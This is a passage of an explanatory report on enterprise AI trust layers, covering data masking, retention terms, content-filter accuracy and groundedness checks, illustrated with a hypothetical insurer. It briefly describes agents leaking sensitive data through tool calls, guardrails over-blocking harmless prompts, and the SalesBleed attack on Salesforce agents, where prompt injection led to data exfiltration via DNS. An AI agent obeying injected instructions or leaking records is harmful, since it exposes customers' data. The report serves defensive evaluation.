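The layer gives Anna the same placeholder in her message and in the claim record, so the model can link both to the same person. It misses the misspelt surname and the shortened account number in the note. It also leaves in the mention of dialysis, which is probably the most sensitive detail in the prompt.

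Masking can also remove too much. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of a user who wants help downloading an Amazon app. The layer masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the prompt that reaches the model no longer identifies the app. In another example, the layer misclassifies a ten-digit sales order number as a US phone number.

Restoring masked details in the reply fails if the model has altered a placeholder or if the restored word needs a different ending. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two small models write summaries and reply letters from masked documents. Beskorovainyi's own masking engine restored at least 99% of placeholders in English, but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. An insurer that writes to policyholders in a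 heavily inflected language should test restoration before launch.

Salesforce's version has practical limits too. According to Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, developers must specify the language and locale in their requests, and turning on masking limits every model to 65,536 tokens (roughly 50,000 English words), which may be too few for a long claims file.

### How often a detector has to be right

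A detector that catches 95% of sensitive items can still leave many prompts only partly masked, because a prompt usually holds several such items. If a prompt holds four and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that the layer masks all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If 50,000 of the insurer's monthly prompts hold four items each, about 9,300 of them will reach the model with at least one item unmasked. To fully mask 99% of such prompts, the insurer would need a detector that catches about 99.75% of sensitive items.

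| Sensitive items in the prompt | Fully masked at 90% recall | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 26 | 6% | 26% | 77% |

Errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time. More prompts are therefore fully masked than the table suggests, but the rest expose more items each on average. The expected number of exposed items stays the same, at 10,000 a month in the insurer's case.

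The last row matches a real test. Beskorovainyi generated 1,000 UK documents, such as contracts and medical discharge summaries, with about 26 sensitive values each. The best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the documents, which would correspond to a recall of about 97% per value if errors were independent. Beskorovainyi's engine left one visible in 0.2%, but its development relied on documents from the same generator, and nobody has tested it on real documents.

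### What detectors catch in practice

Published recall figures vary widely. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested two detectors on clean English sentences and on messy ones with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. One was Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with a language model for names, and the other was Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right words at all, so redaction would do somewhat worse than their figures.

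*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compares a small detector built at Cisco with three others. For each type of data, each detector was set to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic records in 25 languages and separately examines highly sensitive details such as health, religion and criminal records. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 language-country combinations and counts a detection only if its boundaries are exactly right.

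| Data | Comparison | Detector | Recall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Clean / messy English | Presidio | 97% / 95% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Places | Clean / messy English | Presidio | 73% / 46% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Card numbers | Clean / messy English | Presidio | 90% / 70% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Card numbers | Clean / messy English | Qwen2.5-3B | 100% / 54% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
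| Card, social security and tax numbers | English / Hindi | Cisco's detector | 100% / 65% | Hsu and Berlin |
| Card, social security and tax numbers | English / Hindi | NVIDIA GLiNER | 66% / 41% | Hsu and Berlin |
| Highly sensitive details | 25 languages together | Presidio / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% / 77% | Vats and colleagues |
| All types | 13 locales together | GPT-4o / GPT-4o with patterns | 44% / 61% | Rajgarhia and colleagues |

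Detection can be unreliable in European languages too. For the same three kinds of number, NVIDIA's detector caught 62% in German and 54% in Dutch, while Cisco's caught 98.9% and 100%. The combined system that Rajgarhia and colleagues built ranged from 45% in Vietnamese to 79% in Belgian Dutch.

Measured recall can depend as much on the test set as on the detector. NVIDIA's detector caught 69% of card numbers in one dataset and 99.7% in another, but NVIDIA had trained it on a separate part of the second dataset. Recall also depends on how the data is labeled. Cisco's detector caught 92% of social security numbers when Hsu and Berlin scored it with their own labels, but 24% with the dataset's original labels, which included many numbers that nothing in the sentence identified as social security numbers. A vendor that quotes a single recall figure should therefore say which data, language and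 labels it used. Salesforce says its detectors were effective in internal tests but gives no figures alongside that claim, and it warns that no model can guarantee 100% accuracy.

Large language models do much better than pattern matching on the hardest material. On shortened details, such as the last digits of an account number, Vats and colleagues measured a recall of 2% for Presidio and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would probably catch more. But a language model must read the unmasked text to mask it, so the insurer would want to run the model somewhere it already trusts.

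A cheaper improvement is to train a small detector on the company's own messages. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that a standard small model outperformed OpenAI's ready-made detector after training on about 500 labelled examples of English text, or about 1,000 of medical text. These examples were synthetic, but the insurer's staff could label 1,000 real messages in a few days.

Even if a tool detected every identifier, the remaining text could still contain clues to who someone is. *CAMP* (2026), a proposal for masking across whole conversations, argues that tools that mask one message at a time cannot handle details that together identify a person over many messages. A user might mention her street in one message, her husband's illness in the next and her employer in a third. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) adds that a model with web search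 can check such details against public sources. Removing more context would reduce this risk, but often make the text less useful.

### Zero data retention

The model provider receives whatever masking misses. Salesforce's agreements forbid providers from keeping that text or training models on it. The ban on keeping text greatly reduces how much of the insurer's data a later break-in at the provider could expose. A provider that kept prompts for 30 days would hold about 100,000 of the insurer's prompts at any time, compared with fewer than one on average if it deleted each prompt after five seconds of processing.

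Contracts often have exceptions, most commonly for abuse monitoring. Many providers keep prompts for a limited period, often about 30 days, so that software or staff can check them for misuse, and a customer may need separate approval to opt out. Other exceptions cover illegal content, court orders to preserve data, and features that require storage, such as uploaded files or saved conversations. An insurer should ask whether its vendor's agreement covers every model and feature the assistant uses, because a new feature may have different terms.

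Zero retention also does not protect a prompt during the seconds when the provider is processing it. Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider, but in ordinary use the provider's servers decrypt it so that the model can process it. During that time, a forgotten debugging log could copy the text or an intruder could read it. Masking keeps details such as account numbers out of this process by removing them before the prompt reaches the provider, instead of relying on the provider to delete them afterward.

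The agreement binds the provider and not the vendor. Anna's original message can remain in Salesforce's audit trail long after OpenAI has deleted it.

### Running the model inside the vendor's network

A vendor can avoid sending prompts to an outside provider by hosting the model itself. Salesforce announced this for Agentforce, starting with Anthropic's Claude models. The models run through Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosting other companies' models. Salesforce says all traffic stays within its virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud provider's network. Anna's prompt would then reach a Claude model without passing through Anthropic's servers.

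This hosting arrangement gives stronger protection than a retention promise because one fewer company handles the data. The insurer still has to trust Salesforce and Amazon, which runs the servers. Hosting also doesn't protect against a forgotten open folder or a hidden instruction in a repair quotation, since those problems arise before the prompt reaches any model. An insurer with enough technical staff could run an openly available model on its own servers, but it would have to maintain the model and might have to accept a weaker one.

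The boundary is also becoming harder to draw. In August, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced a plug-in with 37 ready-made sales skills that lets staff read and update Salesforce records from inside Claude. The plug-in sends records to Claude, whereas Salesforce previously brought the model to the records. A company that chose Salesforce for its hosting should ask where those conversations run and whose retention terms apply.

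### Why Salesforce turned masking off for agents

Salesforce turned masking off for Agentforce, probably in 2024, the year it launched the product. According to its undated article explaining the decision, masking adds delay and interferes with how an agent plans and carries out its steps, and many customers reported less accurate answers when it was on.

The article's example is an agent that has to look up a customer record and list similar accounts. The agent needs details from the first record to judge similarity, but masking may have replaced them. The insurer would have a similar problem when checking for duplicate claims. If one claim names "Anna Weber" and another "A. Weber", the layer may replace the names with PERSON_0 and PERSON_1, and the agent loses its best clue that they are the same person. A search of the claims system for "PERSON_0" would also find nothing unless the layer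 restored the name first.

Instead of masking data, Salesforce relies first on its zero-retention agreements, then on customer-defined guardrails and on controls over which data the agent can access. The next planned addition was to host Claude inside Salesforce's own network.

Salesforce's rule of thumb is that masking works as before for anything outside Agentforce. The ready-made features Service Replies, Field Summaries and Work Summaries can still use it, and so can prompt templates that run in Prompt Builder, Salesforce's tool for writing prompts, or through Flow, its automation tool. The insurer could therefore see masked prompts when it tests a template and unmasked ones when its agent goes live.

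### Conflicting accounts

Other descriptions of the product suggest that masking does apply to agents. In April 2026, heise online wrote that when an AI agent processes a request, the Trust Layer replaces personal information with placeholders before the prompt goes to an outside model. Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* places the layer between the "user interface/agent" and the models, and its entry for masking makes no exception for agents.

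The specific documentation is more believable because Salesforce states on several pages that masking is off for agents, explains why on one of them, and has little reason to invent a gap in its own protection. The statement was still on the training page in a copy from July 2026, three months after the heise report. Perhaps heise was describing the Trust Layer's general design, which includes masking, and left out the exception for agents.

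Salesforce could change this in any release, so the insurer should check for itself. It can create a fictional policyholder with a distinctive name, have the agent handle a claim for that person, and check the audit trail to see whether the prompt sent to the model contains the name, which would mean masking is off.

### Whether the decision was right

The best independent support for Salesforce comes from Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They ran five models on 11 benchmarks with the original text and again with placeholders for names, places and other identifying details. On a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, scores fell by 0.22 to 0.47 on a 0-to-1 scale. Answering from retrieved records is much of what a business agent does. Telling the model that the text had placeholders didn't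 help.

But scores on several other benchmarks, including one on following complex instructions, typically fell by less than 0.05. The masking was also heavier than the insurer would need. It replaced "London" as well as people's names, and questions about public facts are very hard to answer without such names. All five models are now old, but the stronger ones lost the most, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models handle masking better.

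Other evidence suggests that the masking method matters a great deal. In conversations with seven leading models, *Say Something Else* (2026) found that replacing sensitive details with pseudonyms kept 98.5% of the answers' usefulness, while leaving the details out kept only 86.6%. The test did not involve an agent planning tool calls, so it doesn't refute what Salesforce's customers reported, but it does suggest that Salesforce could have tried better substitutes before giving up on masking.

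The argument about delay is weaker. Hsu and Berlin measured typical detection times of 20 to 174 milliseconds per text on one graphics card. If an agent calls the model six times for one message, masking would add about 0.1 to 1 second. On a phone call, people would notice a delay of 1 second but not 0.1. Salesforce gives no figures for its own delay or for the loss of accuracy.

A more serious problem is that two of the substitutes for masking, zero retention and in-network hosting, protect only against the model provider. An attacker who manipulates the agent doesn't need the provider's help. In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records to attackers. The attack used prompt injection, then smuggled the data out through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses.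 Neither safeguard would stop data from leaving that way.

The security firm PromptArmor recommends masking because a manipulated agent cannot reveal details that the model never received. But the attacker still gets those details if the layer restores them before the text goes out, for example by automatically replacing ACCOUNT_0 with the real account number.

Prompt instructions are not a reliable replacement either. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that 36–76% of agents' tool calls leaked sensitive data even when the prompt told the agent to protect privacy. According to Salesforce's training material, some rules forbid companies from exposing certain data to a language model at all, and a customer may want to hide such data even with zero retention in place.

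Salesforce has a good case for letting agents read names and company details, which they often need to find and compare records, but a much weaker case for account numbers. An agent that changes Anna's payout account has to pass the new number to the payment system, but the model doesn't need to read it. The layer could give the model a placeholder and restore the number only inside the one tool approved to make the change. Masking selected fields would therefore have been better than turning masking off altogether. While masking is off, an insurer using Agentforce has to keep account numbers and medical notes out of the records its agent can open.

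## Screening prompts and responses for harmful content

Trust layers screen prompts and responses for harmful content, even when it contains no personal data. At an insurer, for example, a policyholder might threaten a claims handler or ask for help faking a burglary, or the model might reply cruelly to a grieving widow. Some trust layers only record what they find, and those that block content differ enormously in how much they catch.

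### Four kinds of detector

Most content filters are classifiers, small models that only sort text into categories. Salesforce pairs a rule-based profanity filter with a classifier it trained on more than 2.3 million texts. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate, violence and physical harm. Microsoft runs several classifiers together for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but the vendor fixes the categories. An insurer can make a hate detector more sensitive, but can't set it to detect requests to exaggerate a claim.

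A language model can instead judge each message against a written policy. Databricks lets customers write a policy of up to 5,000 characters and advises them to define violations narrowly, give examples and use a separate check for each concern. The insurer's policy might flag requests for help inventing a claim, but not questions about what counts as fraud or reports of fraud by someone else. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by a firm that tests AI models, includes a sample policy that similarly lets people raise sensitive subjects for education, news, fiction or prevention.

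Judges make mistakes when they lack context. Databricks sends its judge only the latest message, so the judge cannot detect harassment that builds up over ten messages. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 guardrails and found that 12 did better on conversations than on single requests when the subject was computer code, and 13 did when it was cybersecurity.

Keyword rules are the simplest detectors. Staff can add a word quickly, and the rule will catch it every time, even when it is harmless. Salesforce gives the example of a filter that blocks "How do I force kill a computer program". An insurer's policyholders routinely write about fires, assaults and deaths, so a list of violent words would flag many legitimate messages. A keyword rule suits something narrower, such as the name of a product that the insurer has withdrawn. Topic rules are more flexible because the customer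 describes a subject and a model decides whether a message falls under it. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, a description can have up to 200 characters in the older Classic tier, which is enough for a rule and perhaps one exception, and up to 1,000 in the Standard tier.

Detectors for prompt injection are often classifiers too, and customers can usually adjust only their sensitivity. They check only the text they receive. Databricks' detector reads the user's latest message, so it would check the hidden line in Anna Weber's repair quotation only if the application had pasted the quotation into that message. Salesforce's detector is a separate setting and still in beta. PromptArmor warns that, under the beta terms, Salesforce appears to train AI on customer data when the setting is on, so the insurer should read those terms before turning it on. Determined attackers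 get past all these filters more often than ordinary users do.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured how much delay different guardrails add. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, but delay is fairly easy to measure.

| Detector | Delay per check | Running cost | What the customer can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier or cloud filtering service | 0.04–0.4 seconds | Low | Categories and thresholds |
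| Language model as judge | 0.4–9 seconds | Tokens for the policy and the message, at every check | The whole policy |
| Keyword rule | Almost none | Almost none | The word list |
| Small injection detector | Under 0.1 seconds | Low | Usually only sensitivity |

The judges' delays were measured on models that are now old. Judges were slowest, at 8 to 9 seconds, when asked to reason step by step before answering, and the reasoning did not reliably help. On a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 0.96 to 0.82 when it reasoned first, meaning it raised more false alarms.

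Cost is less of a problem than delay for a company of the insurer's size. A full-length policy is about 1,200 tokens, and a message might add 150, so checking 100,000 messages a month would take 135 million tokens. That would cost about $68 at an assumed price of $0.50 per million. Applying three policies to both prompts and responses would cost roughly $400 a month, far less than one employee's salary.

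### How many blocks are right

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly messages broke a rule, and fewer than a third of the detector's flags were correct. If only 500 messages break the content policy, a filter with the same 90% recall and 2% false positive rate blocks 450 of them and 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless messages, so only about 18% of its blocks are correct.

| | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 0.2% |
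|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 450 | 450 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 1,990 | 199 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 18% | 69% |

The general formula for the share of blocks that are right, which statisticians call precision, is:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of messages that break the policy. When *p* is small, as it is for almost any business assistant, *f* affects precision far more than *r* does. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the insurer's precision only from 18% to 20%. For at least half of the flagged messages to be real violations, the filter would need a false positive rate below about 0.45%.

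False alarms also add up across filters. If the insurer turns on five filters that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, together they will flag almost 10% of those messages.

One way to reduce false alarms is to have a slower model review the messages that a fast one flags. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, a post by MdKamranA, an employee of the business-software company ServiceNow, describes such a system. A classifier from Virtue AI scans everything, and a language model reviews only what the classifier flags. In the insurer's case, the language model would read 2,440 messages a month instead of 100,000. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the real violations, the insurer would block 199 harmless messages and about 428 violations, so 68% of its blocks would be correct.

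The judge cannot recover the 50 violations that the classifier missed, because the classifier sends it only flagged content. The classifier therefore needs a low threshold, with the judge removing the extra false alarms. The ServiceNow employee calls the company's false positive rate "very low" but gives no figure. For the same volume of harmless content, a rate of 2% would produce ten times as many false alarms as a rate of 0.2%.

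### Setting the threshold

A threshold is the score or level at which a filter acts, and vendors base it on different measures. Microsoft rates severity, meaning how bad the content is. Amazon's filters rate confidence, meaning how likely the text is to be harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If a policyholder calls a claims handler an idiot, a severity filter may pass the message as mild, while a confidence filter may block it because it is clearly an insult.

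The names of the settings are also confusing. In AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, "High" is the strongest level of filtering. Barnes explains in *Configuring Now Assist Guardian* that "High" in ServiceNow's product makes the filter act only on the worst content, so an administrator who chose it to be safe would get the weakest filter. Salesforce's scores are similarly confusing, because 1 is the worst toxicity score in a category but the best overall safety score.

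Developers commonly set the threshold at 0.5 for filters that produce a score between 0 and 1. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) found that this was often a poor choice. Two widely used safety classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. At 0.5 they missed many violations that a lower threshold would have caught. But the best threshold for a test set with many violations is probably too low for the insurer, whose harmless messages outnumber the violations by about 200 to 1. The insurer would have to choose a threshold using its own messages.

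An insurer can block clear violations and send doubtful messages to a person only if the filter gives the doubtful messages middling scores. Tasawong and colleagues gave three models prompts that human annotators had found ambiguous, and the models mostly rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A rule that sends messages scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to staff would therefore miss many of the cases that most need a human decision. Databricks' product doesn't offer such a rule. Its judge reports a confidence level, but the gateway blocks every message the judge flags, regardless of that level.

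### What happens to a flagged message

After a filter flags a message, the system can block it, rewrite it, attach a warning, send the user elsewhere or only log the result. The right action depends on the category of harm. For example, an insurer's chatbot can show an error message or a stock refusal to a policyholder who asks for help faking a burglary. The same response would be terrible for someone who writes that they can't go on after a house fire. The insurer should pass that person to a trained member of staff straight away.

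ServiceNow has a version of this for sensitive subjects such as workplace safety and pay. Its filter can redirect an employee to a live agent or help them open a case with HR, and the employee can override a mistaken redirection. This makes false alarms much less disruptive, so the filter can be more sensitive. Rewriting works well for swearing in a draft reply, because the system can remove one word and keep the rest. Swearing by policyholders probably only needs to be logged, since people often swear when reporting problems such as a leaking ceiling.

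Vendors' defaults differ, and some filters block nothing until the customer changes something.

| Product | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Salesforce Models API | Scores each response for toxicity, returns a flag to the application and stores the result |
| ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian | No detection of offensive content until an administrator turns it on for each application |
| Microsoft Foundry | Blocks content of medium or high severity in all four categories, in prompts and responses |
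| Databricks Unity AI Gateway | Nothing until an administrator adds a guardrail, which then enforces its verdicts unless set to log only |

Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* still leaves blocking to developers and customers, as the company's early design did. A customer that never writes a blocking rule will therefore record offensive replies but still send them. The document also explains that a negative result means only that the model didn't detect toxicity, not that the text is free of it.

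Microsoft's default is stricter, but it still lets low-severity content through. When Microsoft blocks content, it returns an error that names the category responsible, which helps developers trace false alarms. AWS lets administrators choose whether to block harmful content or only detect it, and set different filtering levels for prompts and responses.

Sources disagree about which detector ServiceNow uses by default. Barnes, also a ServiceNow employee, writes that it is the company's own. MdKamranA writes that it depends on the language model's host, so an assistant running on a Microsoft-hosted model uses Microsoft's filter and one on an Amazon-hosted model uses Amazon's. The choice matters because these filters have performed very differently in tests. Administrators should check the settings page, which shows the current choice.

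For new deployments, Barnes recommends starting with the most sensitive setting in log-only mode, studying what the filter flags and then deciding what to block. This is good advice for profanity and off-topic questions. For public-facing assistants, Barnes recommends blocking suspected prompt injection from the start, which also seems right, because attacks that succeed during a month of log-only mode could do a lot of damage.

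### False alarms in published tests

Two filters can catch nearly the same share of malicious prompts even though one raises about twenty times as many false alarms. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from early 2025, Unit 42 tested the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells its own AI protection. The platforms have probably changed since the test. The last two columns of the table apply the test results to the insurer's 100,000 messages.

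| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmless messages the insurer would block each month | Share of the insurer's blocks that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | About 100 | 73% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | About 600 | 43% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | About 13,000 | 3% |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless ones. Most of its false alarms were questions about mathematics, which policyholders rarely ask, so the insurer's false-alarm rate would differ. Platform 1's rate is based on a single blocked prompt and could easily be several times too low or too high.

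Kuamr and colleagues found a similar contrast between Amazon's and Microsoft's filters, using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. On one set of harmful requests, Amazon's filter scored 0.92 and Microsoft's scored 0.01. On a public collection of harmless instructions, many of which ask the model to play a role such as a travel guide, Microsoft's filter scored 0.995 and Amazon's scored 0.11. Microsoft's score on the harmless instructions means little, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 1. Amazon's score means it flagged most of the collection, perhaps because instructions to play a role resemble prompt injection. An insurer that starts its prompts with "You are a helpful claims assistant" should check that this wording does not set off the filter.

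F1 scores from a test are also hard to apply to a real product, since they depend on the proportion of violations in the test. The table shows one filter, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, on three kinds of traffic.

| Share of messages that break the policy | Share of blocks that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in Kang and colleagues' test | 98% | 0.94 |
| 7%, as in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts | 77% | 0.83 |
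| 0.5%, as at the insurer | 18% | 0.31 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an F1 of 0.94 for a filter that is wrong about most of what it blocks at an insurer, because violations are rarer there than in the vendor's test data. The insurer should instead ask for the filter's recall and false positive rate, which do not change just because violations are rarer.

Artificial Analysis tested a range of safety models and reported missed harmful prompts separately from blocked harmless ones. It used 7,232 prompts from three public sets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests, and 450 that test whether a model blocks harmless questions containing alarming words. No single guardrail was best, because some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends that consumer chat products favour letting safe content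 through, and that clinical or safety-critical products favour catching harm. An insurer's claims assistant is probably closer to consumer chat for most categories of harmful content.

The benchmark has some limits for a buyer. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. The benchmark tested prompts, not responses, and left out the filtering services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its headline score gives each set equal weight, so the 450 handmade questions count as much in total as the 5,083 real prompts.

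### Risks outside the standard categories

Much of the content a business wants to block is not hateful, violent or sexual. Kang and colleagues drew more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and human resources. They had language models write messages that break the rules and harmless messages on the same subjects, then tested 19 guardrails on both. The table gives recall for the Microsoft and Amazon products and for Granite Guardian 3B, a small safety model from IBM.

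| Test | Microsoft Azure Content Safety | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | IBM Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on social media | 13% | 28% | 82% |
| Human resources, service companies | 3% | 43% | 89% |
| Finance | 0% | 53% | 86% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33% | 74% |
| EU data protection rules | 0.3% | 36% | 88% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 80% | 90% |

Microsoft's zero in finance is understandable because the finance messages ask for help with things like money laundering and false accounts, which none of the product's four harm categories covers. The insurer's fake burglary would probably pass as well. The low figure for social media is harder to excuse, because hate and harassment are common there, though the threshold may be part of the reason. Tasawong and colleagues used a measure that takes every threshold into account, and Microsoft's filter did moderately well, scoring 80 out of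 100 on general English prompts.

IBM's model has far higher recall, but recall doesn't measure false alarms. Since about half the test messages were harmless, the model's recall and F1 are enough to estimate its false positive rate. That rate was only about 4% in finance but nearly 50% on social media. The harmless messages were deliberately close to violations, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. Even so, an insurer that chose this model for its recall alone might get more false alarms than it expected.

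These results also call for caution because the test messages are synthetic and two of the researchers list an affiliation with Virtue AI, the guardrail vendor that supplies ServiceNow. The test may also have used Amazon's older filters. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (AWS, 2025) describes a Standard tier, introduced that June, that handles context and typing errors better. But the gaps between domains are so large that a buyer shouldn't rely on a general safety score. For fraud, the insurer needs a topic rule or a judge with a dedicated policy, and it needs to measure that check on its own examples.

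### Screening the reply

Harmful responses are harder to filter than harmful prompts, partly because the model has already refused many harmful requests. In Unit 42's test, the three platforms' output filters caught two, one and none of the 123 malicious cases. Many of the others needed no filter because the model had declined to answer, so the low counts overstate the filters' weakness. They still suggest that a buyer cannot count on the output filter to catch what the input filter missed.

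Output filters perform worst when an innocent question gets a harmful answer. Tasawong and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified more than 99% of such pairs, often passing both the question and the answer. Most of the insurer's policyholders ask innocent questions, so most harmful replies would be of this kind. False statements about what a policy covers are a different problem, and catching them requires checking the answer against the policy wording.

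Output filters also conflict with streaming, where a reply appears word by word as the model writes it. A filter that needs the whole reply has to hold it back until the model has finished. Databricks therefore rejects streaming requests wherever an output guardrail is on. MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration business, offers a connection to Microsoft's filter that lets streamed replies through unchecked. If a developer at the insurer turned on streaming to make the assistant feel faster, Databricks would return an error, but with MuleSoft the assistant would seem to work normally while its replies went unscreened.

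### Languages and local norms

Most filters work best in English. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models on 21,640 samples in English and seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Native speakers wrote or checked the samples. Some were general requests from existing English tests, and others concerned local festivals, places and public figures. The hardest were requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos.

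The scores below are rounded to whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. They measure how well a filter balances recall against false alarms across all thresholds. Each cell gives the English score, then the average for the other languages.

| Filter | General prompts | Local subjects | Requests that break local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 79 / 73 | 87 / 76 | 40 / 34 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 80 / 75 | 89 / 83 | 38 / 30 |
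| OpenAI Moderation | 88 / 78 | 95 / 86 | 46 / 40 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 95 / 92 | 99 / 98 | 65 / 60 |

Across all the models, scores averaged between 5 and 6 points lower in the other languages than in English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Scores were about 36 points lower on local taboos than on local subjects, even in English, so a filter can process a language well and still miss content that is offensive locally. Some of that drop may come from the metric, which tends to give lower scores when a set has fewer harmful items. The taboo set had more prompts that annotators considered merely sensitive, and the researchers counted those as safe.

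Telling a judge model to consider local norms helped only when the model already knew them. The instruction raised the score of a model trained on Southeast Asian texts by 7.3 points on taboo-breaking prompts in the local languages, but lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points. An insurer entering a new country therefore cannot fix its filter simply by adding "consider local customs" to the policy. It would do better to have local staff write down what counts as offensive and supply examples.

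Products differ a lot in the languages they support. Salesforce's toxicity detector supports English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Amazon's Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish, while its Standard tier supports up to 60 languages. A supported language may still be screened poorly, so the insurer should ask for recall and the false positive rate in each language its policyholders use. If some of them write in Turkish, which Salesforce's detector does not support, the insurer could send those messages to a different filter or translate them into English and screen the translation. Translation adds delay and can turn a vicious insult into a mild one.

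## Checking that answers are supported by company data

To catch a false claim that Anna Weber's policy covers her kitchen floor, a trust layer has to compare the reply with the company's own documents. This comparison shows whether the reply follows from the retrieved document, but not whether the system retrieved the right document or whether that document is true and current.

### A supported answer can still be wrong

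Suppose Anna asks how much the insurer will pay for water damage to her floor. The insurer cut her limit from $10,000 to $5,000 when her policy renewed in January, so the correct limit is $5,000. The table shows four ways the system could handle her question.

| Document retrieved | Limit in the reply | Right document? | Answer supported? | Document current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday-home policy, limit $2,000 | $2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
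| Anna's policy, limit $5,000 | $50,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna's policy before renewal, limit $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anna's policy, limit $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A support check would catch only the error in the second row. In the third row, the search found Anna's policy and the model read it correctly, but nobody had replaced the file after the renewal, so she may now order a floor that costs twice what the insurer will pay. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its detector tests whether the supplied evidence supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

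Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* unintentionally shows how a corrected answer can match its source but be years out of date. In its example, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the correction feature changes the answer to 4.5% but leaves out the date. Microsoft acknowledged when it launched the feature that better alignment with the source does not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

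Companies can deal with outdated documents by giving each document an owner and an effective date, and by removing old versions from the index. But an insurer has to keep some old versions, because the terms in force on the day of the damage usually apply to the claim. Its search should therefore filter by the date of the damage instead of always taking the newest file.

Unsupported answers remain common even with good documents. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content to 6.5–19.2% of summaries on Vectara's leaderboard in October. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara scores the models with automated detectors, so the detectors' mistakes affect these rates. Short answers about a single policy may also be easier to get right than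 summaries.

### Citations and claim-by-claim checks

Many assistants link each statement to its source, such as section 4.2 of an insurance policy, so a claims handler can check the reply in seconds. Software can confirm that the section exists and contains any quoted words, which catches invented sources. But checking only the link would miss an error such as citing section 4.2 for a $50,000 limit when the section gives $5,000.

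Detectors go further by testing the statements in a reply. *Deepchecks* (2026), which describes a commercial product, sets out a common method. The software finds the passages most relevant to each statement, scores how well they support it, and combines the scores.

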